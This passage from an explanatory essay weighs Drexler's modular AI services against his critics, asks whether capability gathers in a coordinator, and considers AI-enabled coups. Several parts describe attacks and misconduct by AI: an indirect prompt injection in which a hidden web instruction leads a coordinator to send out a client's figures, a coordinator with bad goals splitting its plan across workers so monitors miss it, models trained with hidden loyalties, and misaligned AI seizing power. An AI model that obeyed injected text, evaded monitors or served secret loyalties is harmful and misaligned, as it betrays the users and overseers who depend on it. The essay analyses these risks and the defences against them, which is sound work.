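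Drexler's separation of learning from use answers much of this. Most of the choices on Gwern's list happen during development or within a single calculation. A program that selects which photographs a classifier should train on next doesn't need the power to do anything else, and the finished classifier can stay fixed. A developer of narrow services can therefore use nearly all of these methods.

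The history of language models complicates both positions. These models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how Gwern's tools learn. In his 2023 revision, Drexler took this as a sign that general skills would need less trial and error in the world than people had feared. But people with goals wrote that text, and Gwern notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents well after learning from text alone. Developers could turn the product of this seemingly safe training into an agent by wrapping it in a short program.

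### End-to-end training

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, based his objection on the recent history of machine learning. In a passage Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah writes that wherever end-to-end training is possible, it works better than a structured system. In a structured system, engineers define the stages and what passes between them. A structured speech recogniser might first identify sounds, then assemble them into words, then choose the most likely sentence. End-to-end training adjusts a single network to turn the raw recording into the final transcript, and nobody decides what the intermediate steps should represent.

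End-to-end training has an advantage because it can adjust the early layers to preserve information that later layers need, which a fixed stage would discard. If the first stage of a speech recognizer must output either "b" or "p", the later stages have no record that the sound was ambiguous, though the rest of the sentence might have settled it. Mistakes also accumulate. If three stages are each right 95% of the time, and none can correct another's mistakes, the whole system is right about 86% of the time (0.95³), assuming the errors are independent.

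Shah thought this had already happened in computer vision and language processing and was starting to happen in robotics. He expected structured systems to arrive first because they need less computation, but he thought a monolithic agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, traces this pattern further back in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human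 vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that searched for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

Sutton attributes this to researchers planning as if the available computation were constant. Building in human knowledge helps within a single project, and researchers find it satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and knowledge-based systems plateau because their structure makes poor use of the extra power. He concludes that developers should build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity, chiefly search and learning.

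Sutton's argument counts against Drexler's design only where people fix the services' roles in advance, because those roles depend on human knowledge about how work should be divided. The methods that won in Sutton's examples were all general, but many of the systems they produced were narrow. The 1997 chess program could only play chess, and the statistical speech recognisers could only transcribe speech. One general method could therefore produce many specialised systems. A system could also learn for itself how to divide its work, as the translation network with its thousands of small experts did.

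In his report, Drexler accepted end-to-end training for individual services but doubted that it would extend to everything at once. Training one network end to end requires a single measure of success, and he could not see what measure would teach a system to converse, drive a car and conduct AI research. He also argued that training in one setting can teach a system too little. Children rarely chase balls into the street, so a driving system trained only on roads may not expect it, whereas a component that has learned about people in many settings, including playgrounds, will.

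Predicting the next word turned out to be the measure Drexler could not think of, or at least a good substitute for it, because one simple score applied to text on every subject. The example of the child supports his critics as much as it supports him, because it shows that a driving system benefits from broad knowledge of people, which a developer can supply by training one model broadly instead of connecting a separate component.

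Hanson's objection has held up better. He grants that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but he thinks it is a vast exaggeration to conclude that much larger ones will have little. Even the best systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and he expected systems of wider scope to need more. He adds that beginners in software typically overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without structure. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson also quotes, thought this experience might apply poorly to machine learning, where modularity seemed to matter less than in ordinary programming.

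### Tasks that do not divide and skills that overlap

Ngo gives writing his essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide among separate services. While writing, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading. This impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would pass the result to another that wrote the essay.

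Ngo allows that AGI might well be modular inside, but he objects to requiring that people specify the modules' roles and connections, or even understand them, because he expects learned connections to work much better. Drexler cannot easily drop this requirement, since his case for safety depends on each service having a known task. Ngo remarks that without the requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other general agent.

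Drexler's report offers a partial answer. Engineers usually build something new by combining components that already work, such as a vision system and a planner, so he thinks it misleading to start with an imaginary system that can do everything and ask how to divide it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds the example of spaceflight: no single person understood everything, yet human organisations reached the Moon. This shows that people can divide enormously complex tasks, but not that they lose nothing by doing so. No engineer at a space agency could hold the whole design in mind, so the agency cannot compare divided work with work done by a single mind. An AI system with a large enough memory might make that comparison possible.

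Ngo also stresses that different tasks require many of the same abilities, since people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A single system with those abilities would be even more efficient if it could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thinks such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers worry about, and no longer a service.

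Drexler's own report describes a Google translation network that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than Google used for a single pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Larger multilingual networks later surpassed those single-pair models. Translation is a favourable case because languages have a lot in common, but it shows that tasks can overlap enough for one model to replace a dozen.

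The best reply is that a model can have general abilities while each of its jobs remains bounded. Drexler used translation to make this point too: a good translator needs to know some chemistry and history, but that knowledge does not give it any aim beyond translating. A company can give a general model one task, access to a few files and a fixed budget of computation, and delete its working memory afterwards. Ngo's conclusion that a quick learner cannot be a service therefore seems too strong. However, a general model stays within its bounds for different reasons than a narrow one. A general model assigned to classify images may know how to send an email, which a narrow image classifier cannot do, and only its training and permissions prevent it from sending one.

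### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A service that only finds the termination clause in a contract is easy to test, but a law firm would need many such services, and something with a broad understanding of the business would have to combine them. A service that can negotiate the whole contract needs little help from others, but it has to understand what each party wants and might believe, and those are the abilities it would need to deceive its own client.

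The dilemma leaves room for a middle range in which services are capable enough to combine and limited enough to trust. Whether that range exists and how wide it is depend on the field. Drexler also disputes the first half of the dilemma. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget gives a system no reason to gather resources or protect itself, however capable it is. He adds that a structure of competitors, critics and monitors can be trustworthy even if no component is fully reliable, which depends on the critics catching what the others miss. On the second half, Ngo expected Drexler to say that the service combining the others would itself consist of bounded services. If so, Ngo wrote, their real disagreement is about how competitive a service divided in this way would be.

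### The forecasts and the systems of 2026

By late 2026, developers had chosen to build AI systems from powerful general models. These models run the leading AI products, and companies also use them as agents, often in teams. In the teams that Vals AI tested in 2026, for example, general models did the planning, coding and testing, rather than thousands of narrow systems each trained for its own job.

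Drexler's critics came closer than he did to predicting what developers would train. A single model can learn a very wide range of tasks better than Drexler expected in 2019, in large part because knowledge is shared across tasks, as Ngo argued. Such models can also take on a new task from a written instruction, which is roughly the quick learning that he thought would not fit the services model. Gwern was right that developers would turn systems that answer questions into systems that act.

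The critics were less accurate about how general systems would arrive. Shah expected comprehensive services to come first and a monolithic agent to displace them. Narrow services did come first, in translation and image recognition for example, but large gaps remained when general models arrived and supplied many of the missing services. Ngo had suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding where data was plentiful without learning to reason generally. Current models do reason across fields, so that explanation for an age of narrow services has failed.

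Drexler was closer to right about how people would use the models, since companies typically give their agents bounded assignments. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further, stating that systems of several components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of a coordinator, has become central. Drexler is assessing his own forecast there, and the support he cites for the first claim is a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research. That first claim is also compatible with his critics' view, because a general model with a search tool and a program that checks its output is a system of several components, even though one model does all the reasoning.

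Ngo expected interfaces that people could understand to be very uncompetitive. He was right about the insides of models, where the learned representations are hard to interpret and no engineer designed them. But developers mostly use ordinary language to connect agents, and any employee could read the instructions that the lead agent in Anthropic's research feature writes for its subagents. Language models learned from human text, so they handle ordinary language well. This provides some of the transparency Drexler wanted, though a readable message may leave out some of what influenced the agent that wrote it.

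Commercial success doesn't by itself show that one agent would beat a team, because the same general model can serve as either. Only controlled comparisons can show which works better. The argument about removing people is also unsettled. Lead agents now decide how to divide and check a piece of work, but Drexler always expected machines to take over such tactical decisions. He and Ngo disagree about whether a board would still want a person as chief executive to make the final choice if it could get equally good strategy without one.

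## The case that a modular system still concentrates capability in its coordinator

A third position accepts Drexler's view that engineers may build advanced AI from separate components, but adds that something must combine those components to do a whole job, and that whatever combines them can use them all. A system of a thousand narrow services might therefore still have one coordinator that directs everything they can do.

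### Ngo's overseer

Ngo argues for this position in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, where he grants for the sake of argument that the first superintelligent system will be a collection of services, each bounded and good at its task. When someone wants a job done for which no service exists, such as moving a factory to another country, another service, which Ngo calls an overseer, has to work out which services can contribute, in what order, and what to do when one fails. He thinks combining services well for arbitrary new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world.

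The overseer would also need to plan, and Ngo expects its planning to be superhuman if it allocates other services on a large scale. It would need to work over long periods as well. Developers train a system in episodes and score its performance within each one. For an image classifier, an episode is a single picture, so training rewards only performance on that picture. Ngo accepts that many services can stay bounded in this way, but an overseer that carries out and monitors a complex plan would probably need episodes of arbitrary length, since moving a factory may take two years. Broad knowledge, skilled planning and long periods of work distinguish a general agent from a service, so the design reintroduces as its overseer the kind of general agent its designers wanted to avoid.

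An overseer with a goal of its own could use safe services to achieve that goal, so the danger would remain even if every service below the overseer passed its tests. Ngo assumes that some combination of services performs well on most complex tasks, noting that developers would otherwise choose a different approach. The risk he describes therefore grows as the modular design becomes more successful.

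Later experiments complicate his claim about broad knowledge. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a coordinator with 7 billion parameters to direct much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the worker model assigned to it, and a list of the earlier results that worker may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor told one model to devise an algorithm and another to write it in Python. The training set had just 960 problems, and the Conductor earned the full reward only when the final answer was correct.

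On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Conductor's teams scored 87.5%, while the best single worker scored 84.8%. Over seven tests, the teams averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 alone averaged 74.8%. A model of the Conductor's size could not have answered most of these questions unaided, so a coordinator evidently does not need to know a subject to direct models that do. There does seem to be a minimum size for a coordinator. *SciOrch* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter coordinator for 16 commercial models, and in preliminary trials a version half that size failed to divide the task validly.

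This weakens Ngo's argument less than it may seem to. The Conductor's plans ended after five steps in an answer that a program could check, whereas nobody will be able to judge the factory move until long after the important decisions. Late in training, the small coordinator also learned to assign one of its workers the job of planner, so it did not do all the planning itself. This supports Drexler by showing that another component can do part of an overseer's work, but it also means that a coordinator's own abilities do not set a firm limit on what it can direct.

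### How capability reaches a coordinator

Even a coordinator that knows little would concentrate capability if people could use most of AI's useful abilities only through it. Its position in the system makes this possible.

The coordinator receives every request. In the financial report described earlier, only Agent A has information about what the report is for. A coordinator that serves a whole company receives requests from every department, which together give it an overview of the business that no worker has.

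The coordinator also chooses which workers to call, and a worker it stops calling has no influence on the result, however good that worker is. If the workers belong to different companies, the choice also determines which companies get paid, and the customer may never learn that the coordinator made it.

Permissions often pass through the coordinator as well. A worker that needs a customer's files or payment account may get access from the coordinator, which must then hold that access or be able to grant it. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that authority moves with tasks in such systems, and that a long chain of delegation can obscure who ultimately authorised an action.

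Finally, the coordinator keeps the record of the work. *ODSA* (2026) describes a problem-solving system in which the orchestrator holds one continuous conversation about the problem and is the only component with a memory. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and receives only the problem and the action it has to carry out. The orchestrator never attempts the problem itself, but it decides what to try next and which of the workers' answers to accept. Since all the components run on one model, the orchestrator's advantage over the workers comes entirely from the information it has and the decisions it controls.

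Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, call a system "centralized" if a small group of agents governs it, and "concentrated" if a small group of agents starts and performs its complex actions. *ODSA*'s design is highly centralised, but many workers do the solving. Drexler's arguments count mostly against concentration in this sense, and very little against centralisation.

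A coordinator need not have all four advantages. The routers discussed earlier choose among models, but they need not hold anyone's permissions or remember earlier tasks. The worry is much stronger for a coordinator that has all four and keeps them from one task to the next.

### A coordinator as a product

The Tokyo company Sakana AI began selling a coordinator called Fugu in June 2026. Its announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, calls the product "a multi-agent system that behaves like a single model". The customer sends a request to one address. Fugu, itself a language model, either answers alone or uses a team of other models from a pool that can include further copies of Fugu. It selects the team, assigns the work, checks it and combines the results without involving the customer.

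Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu. The standard version is close to a router because it picks a single worker for each input and assigns that worker no special role, but it can change its choice as the work proceeds. On a test of command-line tasks, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, switching to Claude at critical points in debugging. The second, Fugu Ultra, builds on the Conductor's method and writes workflows of up to five steps, but it answers more slowly.

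Within a workflow, a Fugu Ultra worker sees another worker's actions and results only if the coordinator has put them on its access list. Sakana AI restricted access because, when workers could see everything, the others followed the first one to act and added little. The company calls this "orchestration collapse". The restriction makes the coordinator the only component that decides what each worker can see during the task, though workers can see the tool use from earlier workflows in the same conversation.

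Fugu Ultra scored higher than each of its three main workers on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one, and fell slightly behind on three. A coordinator can therefore offer customers roughly the best performance its workers can achieve, and often somewhat better, even if its maker trained none of those workers.

Sakana AI presents Fugu as protection against concentration. The company cites the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as proof that access to a model can disappear overnight, and says Fugu can switch to other models if a supplier withdraws. Customers of the standard version can also exclude particular models. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, objected that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool, and that Sakana AI used proprietary ones such as Claude Opus for its benchmarks.

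Both points seem right. Fugu also makes each supplier easier to replace, but every request now passes through Fugu. This gives Sakana AI little power for now, because customers can still buy the main workers directly, and they can leave easily because Fugu's programming interface is compatible with OpenAI's. A coordinator would have a much stronger position if the best workers were available only through it, or if it had years of a customer's records that no competitor could read.

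### Bad goals, compromise and error

A coordinator might do harm because it has bad goals, because an attacker has taken control of it, or because it makes mistakes. The evidence and remedies for these three causes differ a great deal, though people often confuse them.

Ngo is concerned about bad goals. A coordinator with bad goals would plan well and manage its workers competently, but towards the wrong end. It could also be hard to catch. Baek and colleagues note that malicious behaviour can be split among agents and tools, or spread over time, so that no single event looks suspicious enough to trigger an alarm. A coordinator is well placed to do this because its job is to divide tasks, and no worker needs to know the overall purpose.

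It is less clear how a coordinator would come to have such goals. Sakana AI trained Fugu Ultra with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 0 for a plan the software could not read. The reward does not depend on how the coordinator used its workers, which is probably harmless when the task is to answer a question in five steps. The standard version also trained on whole coding sessions, with a reward for finishing the job within a fixed number of turns. Training has thus moved from single answers towards longer work, as Ngo expected, but the episodes still have a firm limit. The argument that a coordinator could have dangerous goals is still about future systems, and these training methods neither confirm nor refute it.

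An attacker can compromise even a coordinator whose goals are sound. In a September 2026 review of 66 studies of agent security, Baek and colleagues compare ways to arrange agents. They write that the hierarchical form, in which an orchestrator directs workers, has security advantages because the orchestrator can enforce one policy everywhere and give each worker only the access it needs. But whoever takes over the orchestrator or its delegation rules can influence many workers at once, which makes the orchestrator "a high-impact point of failure".

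An attacker may not need to break into the system. Suppose someone publishes a web page of market news with a hidden instruction to send the client's unpublished figures to an outside address. Agent B finds the page and passes its text to Agent A along with its other findings. If Agent A treats the instruction as legitimate, it can order D to send the figures, and D has no basis for rejecting an order from its coordinator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the injection had affected only a single worker, the attacker could have used only that worker's access.

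Removing the coordinator creates other weaknesses. When agents work in a chain, each inherits any errors or planted instructions passed on by earlier ones. When they work as equals, a group of compromised agents may create a false consensus. If the membership and connections change during the task, overseers struggle to trace who was allowed to do what. The evidence is too thin to say which form is safest. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with publicly available materials, and only six involved several agents. In one of the six, chains were especially vulnerable to attacks on the messages between agents. In another, which measured leaks of personal data, chains and trees were generally among the arrangements that leaked less.

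Ordinary error is the best documented of the three. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of failed tasks in four kinds of multi-agent system, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. Individual workers accounted for 32.4% of the failures and the orchestrator for a substantial majority. The orchestrator has the harder job, and a bad plan can ruin the work of several good workers, so this result does not show that orchestrators are worse models.

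Zhu and colleagues then studied how certain an orchestrator is about which worker to call next. If it would call worker *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With the seven workers in their experiment, *H* is 0 when the orchestrator is sure of its choice and log₂ 7, or about 2.8, when all seven seem equally suitable. They describe its course over time *t* with the equation

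*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−γ*t*) sin(ω*t* + φ) + β ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀.

The first term is a fading oscillation. Its size *A* reflects the task's difficulty, and it decays at rate γ as the orchestrator tries out workers and settles on a course. The second term grows with the record of past work, and β measures how badly that record distracts the orchestrator. *H*₀ is the baseline uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues report that the equation fits their observations. It can hold only for a limited time, because the logarithm grows without limit while the entropy of seven choices cannot exceed about 2.8 bits. Their runs lasted at most 20 steps.

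If they are right, the record that gives a coordinator its overview also gradually confuses it. They also found that models that reason at length often fail as orchestrators, despite doing very well on isolated tasks, because the accumulated text crowds out relevant information. Together with the small Conductor's success, this suggests that coordination is partly a separate skill from general ability. The overseer therefore looks less like a general agent than Ngo supposed, at least for now. However, the workers in these experiments ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the orchestrators were models from 2025 or earlier, so current failure rates may be quite different.

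An independent check of the finished work will catch many of the coordinator's honest mistakes. Restricting what the coordinator can order helps more against an attacker, who then gains less from a successful attack. A coordinator with bad goals would require both measures, and the checker would have to get its evidence from a source other than the coordinator.

### Sudden gains, and networks without a centre

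A coordinator's skill also matters because it can improve without changes to the rest of the system. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a network that already contains the necessary skills could become much more capable as soon as it gets a better coordinator. Somebody might install the new coordinator deliberately, or an automated process might introduce it.

A hypothetical example shows why the effect could be large. Suppose a job has ten steps, a suitable worker exists for each, and the job succeeds only if the coordinator picks the right worker every time. If it picks correctly with probability *q* at each step, the job succeeds with probability *q*¹⁰, which is about 11% at *q* = 0.8, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. The workers are the same in each case, so testing them individually would not detect the improvement.

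*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a coordinator directed three models of 8 billion parameters each, and only the coordinator learned. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the system scored 61.1% after the first round of training and 82.7% after the fifth. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score rose from 67.0% to 88.4%.

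The best single worker scored 78.2% on MMLU and 72.4% on HumanEval, so the barely trained coordinator had made the team worse than its best member on both tests. Much of the later gain only made up for that loss, and the final team beat its best worker on MMLU by just 4.5 points. The result on HumanEval, a programming test, is more impressive. These gains support the claim that a better coordinator can raise a network's ability without changing the workers. But they are still far from the leap Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, in which a collection of limited agents becomes a general system, and the experiment used three small models rather than a large and varied network.

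Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network without a central coordinator possible, which is a real objection to the view that capability must gather in one place. Markets produce many different things without an overseer. But if agents looked up one another's skills in a directory, its operator would influence which workers get chosen, much as a coordinator does. A group of agents could also become a centre without anyone appointing it to coordinate the rest. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for stable groups of agents with heavy traffic among them, which might become what they call "intelligence cores".

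A network could also hire human experts for narrow jobs, or people for physical work, while still setting the objectives itself. Tomašev and colleagues would count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If the network can pay people to do what it can't, gaps in its abilities offer little protection against a dominant coordinator.

### Dividing the coordinator's job

Several newer proposals show what it might involve to split the overseer into bounded services, as Ngo expected Drexler to suggest.

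Xian and colleagues first consider a single agent that has to choose among many software tools. It must understand every tool, so it needs a very capable model, which they think also raises the chance of misaligned behaviour. In a second design, each software provider supplies an agent that knows the provider's own tools, and the user's agent only has to explain what it needs. In a third, an orchestrator passes the work to separate agents that plan, retrieve and verify, possibly from different providers. Both of these designs demand less of any one agent, but the third still has an orchestrator. Both also add points of failure. Xian and colleagues say that agent systems are considerably easier to manipulate than a single model, because they are decentralised and one defective component can disrupt them.

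A more ambitious scheme borrows from constitutional government. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which the same agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result, and proposes to give these powers to three independent branches:

- Legislation sets the aims and limits of each task and writes them into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that enforce their terms automatically.
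- Execution does the work within those limits, inside protected hardware that can prove which program it ran.
- Adjudication checks the output independently and refers difficult cases to a judicial body. It must do so before the system releases a result or takes an action that nobody can reverse.

In the financial report example, this would prevent Agent A from deciding by itself that the report was good enough. The client's limits would be written into a contract that A could not change, and another agent would have to approve the report before anyone received it. In *ODSA*, by contrast, the orchestrator accepts the answer.

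The price is delay and extra computation. Suppose a job has *n* steps that must follow one another, that each takes *w* seconds to do and *c* seconds to check, and that the checker rejects a share *r* of the attempts, which the worker then repeats. The expected time is

*n*(*w* + *c*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose a task has twenty steps that take 60 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total. Adding a 15-second check to each step brings the total to 25 minutes, and if the checker rejects one attempt in ten and the work is repeated, it takes nearly 28. The rejections may be worth the delay, since they stop bad work from reaching the next step. Checking only the final result would take less time but would catch problems later. Ruan also wants the separation to repeat at each level of a supply chain in which agents hire other agents, so the delays could add up.

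Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, which is behind the system the paper proposes, and the paper's main example is a design for settling cross-border payments rather than a trial. Ruan argues that the scheme makes safety a property of the whole system instead of a burden on individual participants, so a careful agent doesn't lose business to a careless one. That holds only inside the system, because a customer in a hurry can go to a coordinator outside it.

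Tomašev and colleagues want to use the rules of a market to divide coordination. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst or code executor, and receive only the access that role requires. The market would be split into compartments. An agent in the code-execution compartment could not directly call one in the data-access compartment, and its request would have to go through a monitored, deliberately slow gateway. Automatic circuit breakers would react to warning signs, such as one group of agents beginning to monopolise a resource or a sudden surge in transactions. They might raise transaction prices, limit how often certain agents could act, or pause all inessential activity until someone had analysed the problem. An agent that created new agents too fast, or whose test results jumped, could face quarantine and a strict quota of computing power.

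Under such rules a coordinator could still plan a large job, but it could not quickly or secretly assemble every capability in the market. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this arrangement is easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators would supervise visible transactions instead of an opaque process inside one model.

Proponents of a sealed-off market for AI agents acknowledge several drawbacks. Safety checks take time and computing power, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage unless certification lets them charge more. The more tightly the market is sealed off from the outside world, the less useful it is, since its economic value comes from affecting that world. If people must approve consequential actions, a large network could produce more requests than they can read. Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the exact triggers would have to remain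 secret. Beyond these drawbacks, the rules apply only to agents that trade in the market. A company that runs a coordinator and all its workers on its own computers would not need the market, so separate regulation would have to cover it.

Some of a coordinator's advantages are easier to take away than others. A separate service can keep the log, and the market or the customer can hold the permissions and release them for one task at a time. The coordinator still has the information it needs to plan, so the loss is mostly time. The choice of workers is harder to take away, because much of a coordinator's value comes from choosing well, as the experiments with trained coordinators show. The view of the whole task is the hardest. In the financial report, the decision about the restated revenue depended on knowing the report's purpose, and two agents that each knew half of it would probably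 decide worse. Ngo's doubt about competitiveness seems justified here, but it is much less convincing as an objection to separate permissions, logs and approval.

Another drawback of the market rules is that enforcing them requires some central infrastructure to register identities, run the gateways and trigger the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, might capture this infrastructure and then switch off the safeguards or turn them into weapons. They call for technical and social arrangements to keep the enforcers accountable, but do not work out what these would be.

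## The danger of one coordinator in few hands, and the case for central control

A coordinator can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own, withstands every attack and makes no mistakes, because somebody gives it orders. If it can do most of a government's work, the person who commands it no longer needs most of the people who work there. Some writers conclude that many people and firms should have powerful AI. Others think this would be more dangerous still, and would rather give the final say to a single project, a world authority or an AI system.

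Power is already very unequal, though no small group has most of it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

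*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, explains how AI could let a few people gain far more power than anyone has now. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize or govern a country alone. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and a president who ignores a lost election needs officials and police officers who will cooperate. Any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

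Suppose a plot needs 100 helpers, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems that would never expose it replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real decisions are linked, since soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the protection that comes from needing many people shrinks.

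A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the person at the top. Each purchase might look like ordinary modernisation. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few of its employees, might train a model that seems to serve every customer but secretly serves those who trained it. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. An army or a ministry might later install such a model without knowing about its loyalty.

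Davidson and colleagues also fear that a company's leaders could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. If a developer's AI greatly speeds up the company's research, its leaders may for a time have systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run a huge number of copies for their own plans while the public used weaker versions.

A powerful coordinator would make a coup easier. A plotter would need the loyalty of one component instead of thousands. Well-trained workers might refuse to help overthrow a government, but the coordinator could divide the plan so that none of them recognised it. For example, one worker might compile the home addresses of judges while another scheduled a troop exercise.

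In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argues that people who attempt a coup using AI would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, those with aims their makers did not intend, to take power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily have people control it at the same time. This risk would deter a careful plotter, but perhaps not one who expected a rival to act first.

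### The engineers behind the ruler

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that a ruler can escape dependence on other people. His *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. He accepts that dictators will be tempted to automate their subordinates. A general good enough to win wars is also well placed to start a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal subordinates to able ones and have governed badly as a result. AI could help a ruler watch officials more closely or do without them. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

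Officials can still resist a system that monitors them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored pressured local governments, which began to withdraw the system in 2019.

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that the ruler depends on a few engineers to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and can't judge whether they do it honestly. They can decide which threats the system flags, or delay warnings during a revolt. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages, because it could not know which of them it would later need.

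Most autocracies will also have to rent frontier AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026, the export controls that Sakana AI cites barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the end of the month.

These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator could soon rule without depending on anyone, but they are less reassuring for everyone else. A dozen engineers who can blind a ruler are also a small group without an effective check, well placed to install the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. Dependence on American suppliers gives the US government more power. Gunitsky also limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and says a prominent AI researcher told him that the systems would soon run themselves. If AI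 could do the engineers' work, the ruler would no longer need them or the officials they had replaced.

### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

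The figure therefore applies only if both conditions are met. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would get about 11.5% from those cases and would need a separate estimate for the rest. Alignment, as assumed here, means that an AI system reliably does what its controllers want, which is also what people plotting a takeover need. So solving alignment in this sense makes AI less likely to take over by itself, but makes it easier for a few people to use AI to take over.

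Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%. Nonplus explains that a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

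This explanation for the low figure is plausible today, since governments have courts, police and armies and AI companies do not. It would weaken if a government ran its own police and intelligence services on the company's models. The government might then miss the warning signs, particularly if the models had hidden loyalties, and it might not be able to stop the company without the company's help.

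All these numbers rest heavily on judgement. Nonplus gives wide ranges and says that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Small differences in such inputs can change the result a lot. A route with four steps would succeed about 6% of the time if each step had a 50% chance, but about 13% of the time if each had a 60% chance. The exact total is less useful than the reasons given for fearing heads of government more than company heads. The limit of 25 people is also somewhat arbitrary, since a ruling committee of 200 would not count, though people outside it would be about as powerless.

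### Naam's case for plural AI

If the danger is that a few people control the most capable AI, an obvious remedy is to have many people control it. The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam defends this remedy, which he calls plural AI. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says that the concentration of power is the greatest risk, and that spreading AI capabilities widely can make people safer. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. His father learned only after the move, from uncensored books, how much the Egyptian government had lied.

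Naam argues that broad access helps defenders, because people who run websites and other systems can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in them. Plural AI, in his sense, means many owners as well as many models. He prefers several competing developers with closed models to a single laboratory, because competition makes a monopoly less likely, and he thinks open-weight models add further protection. He would also like people to use one developer's AI to check another's.

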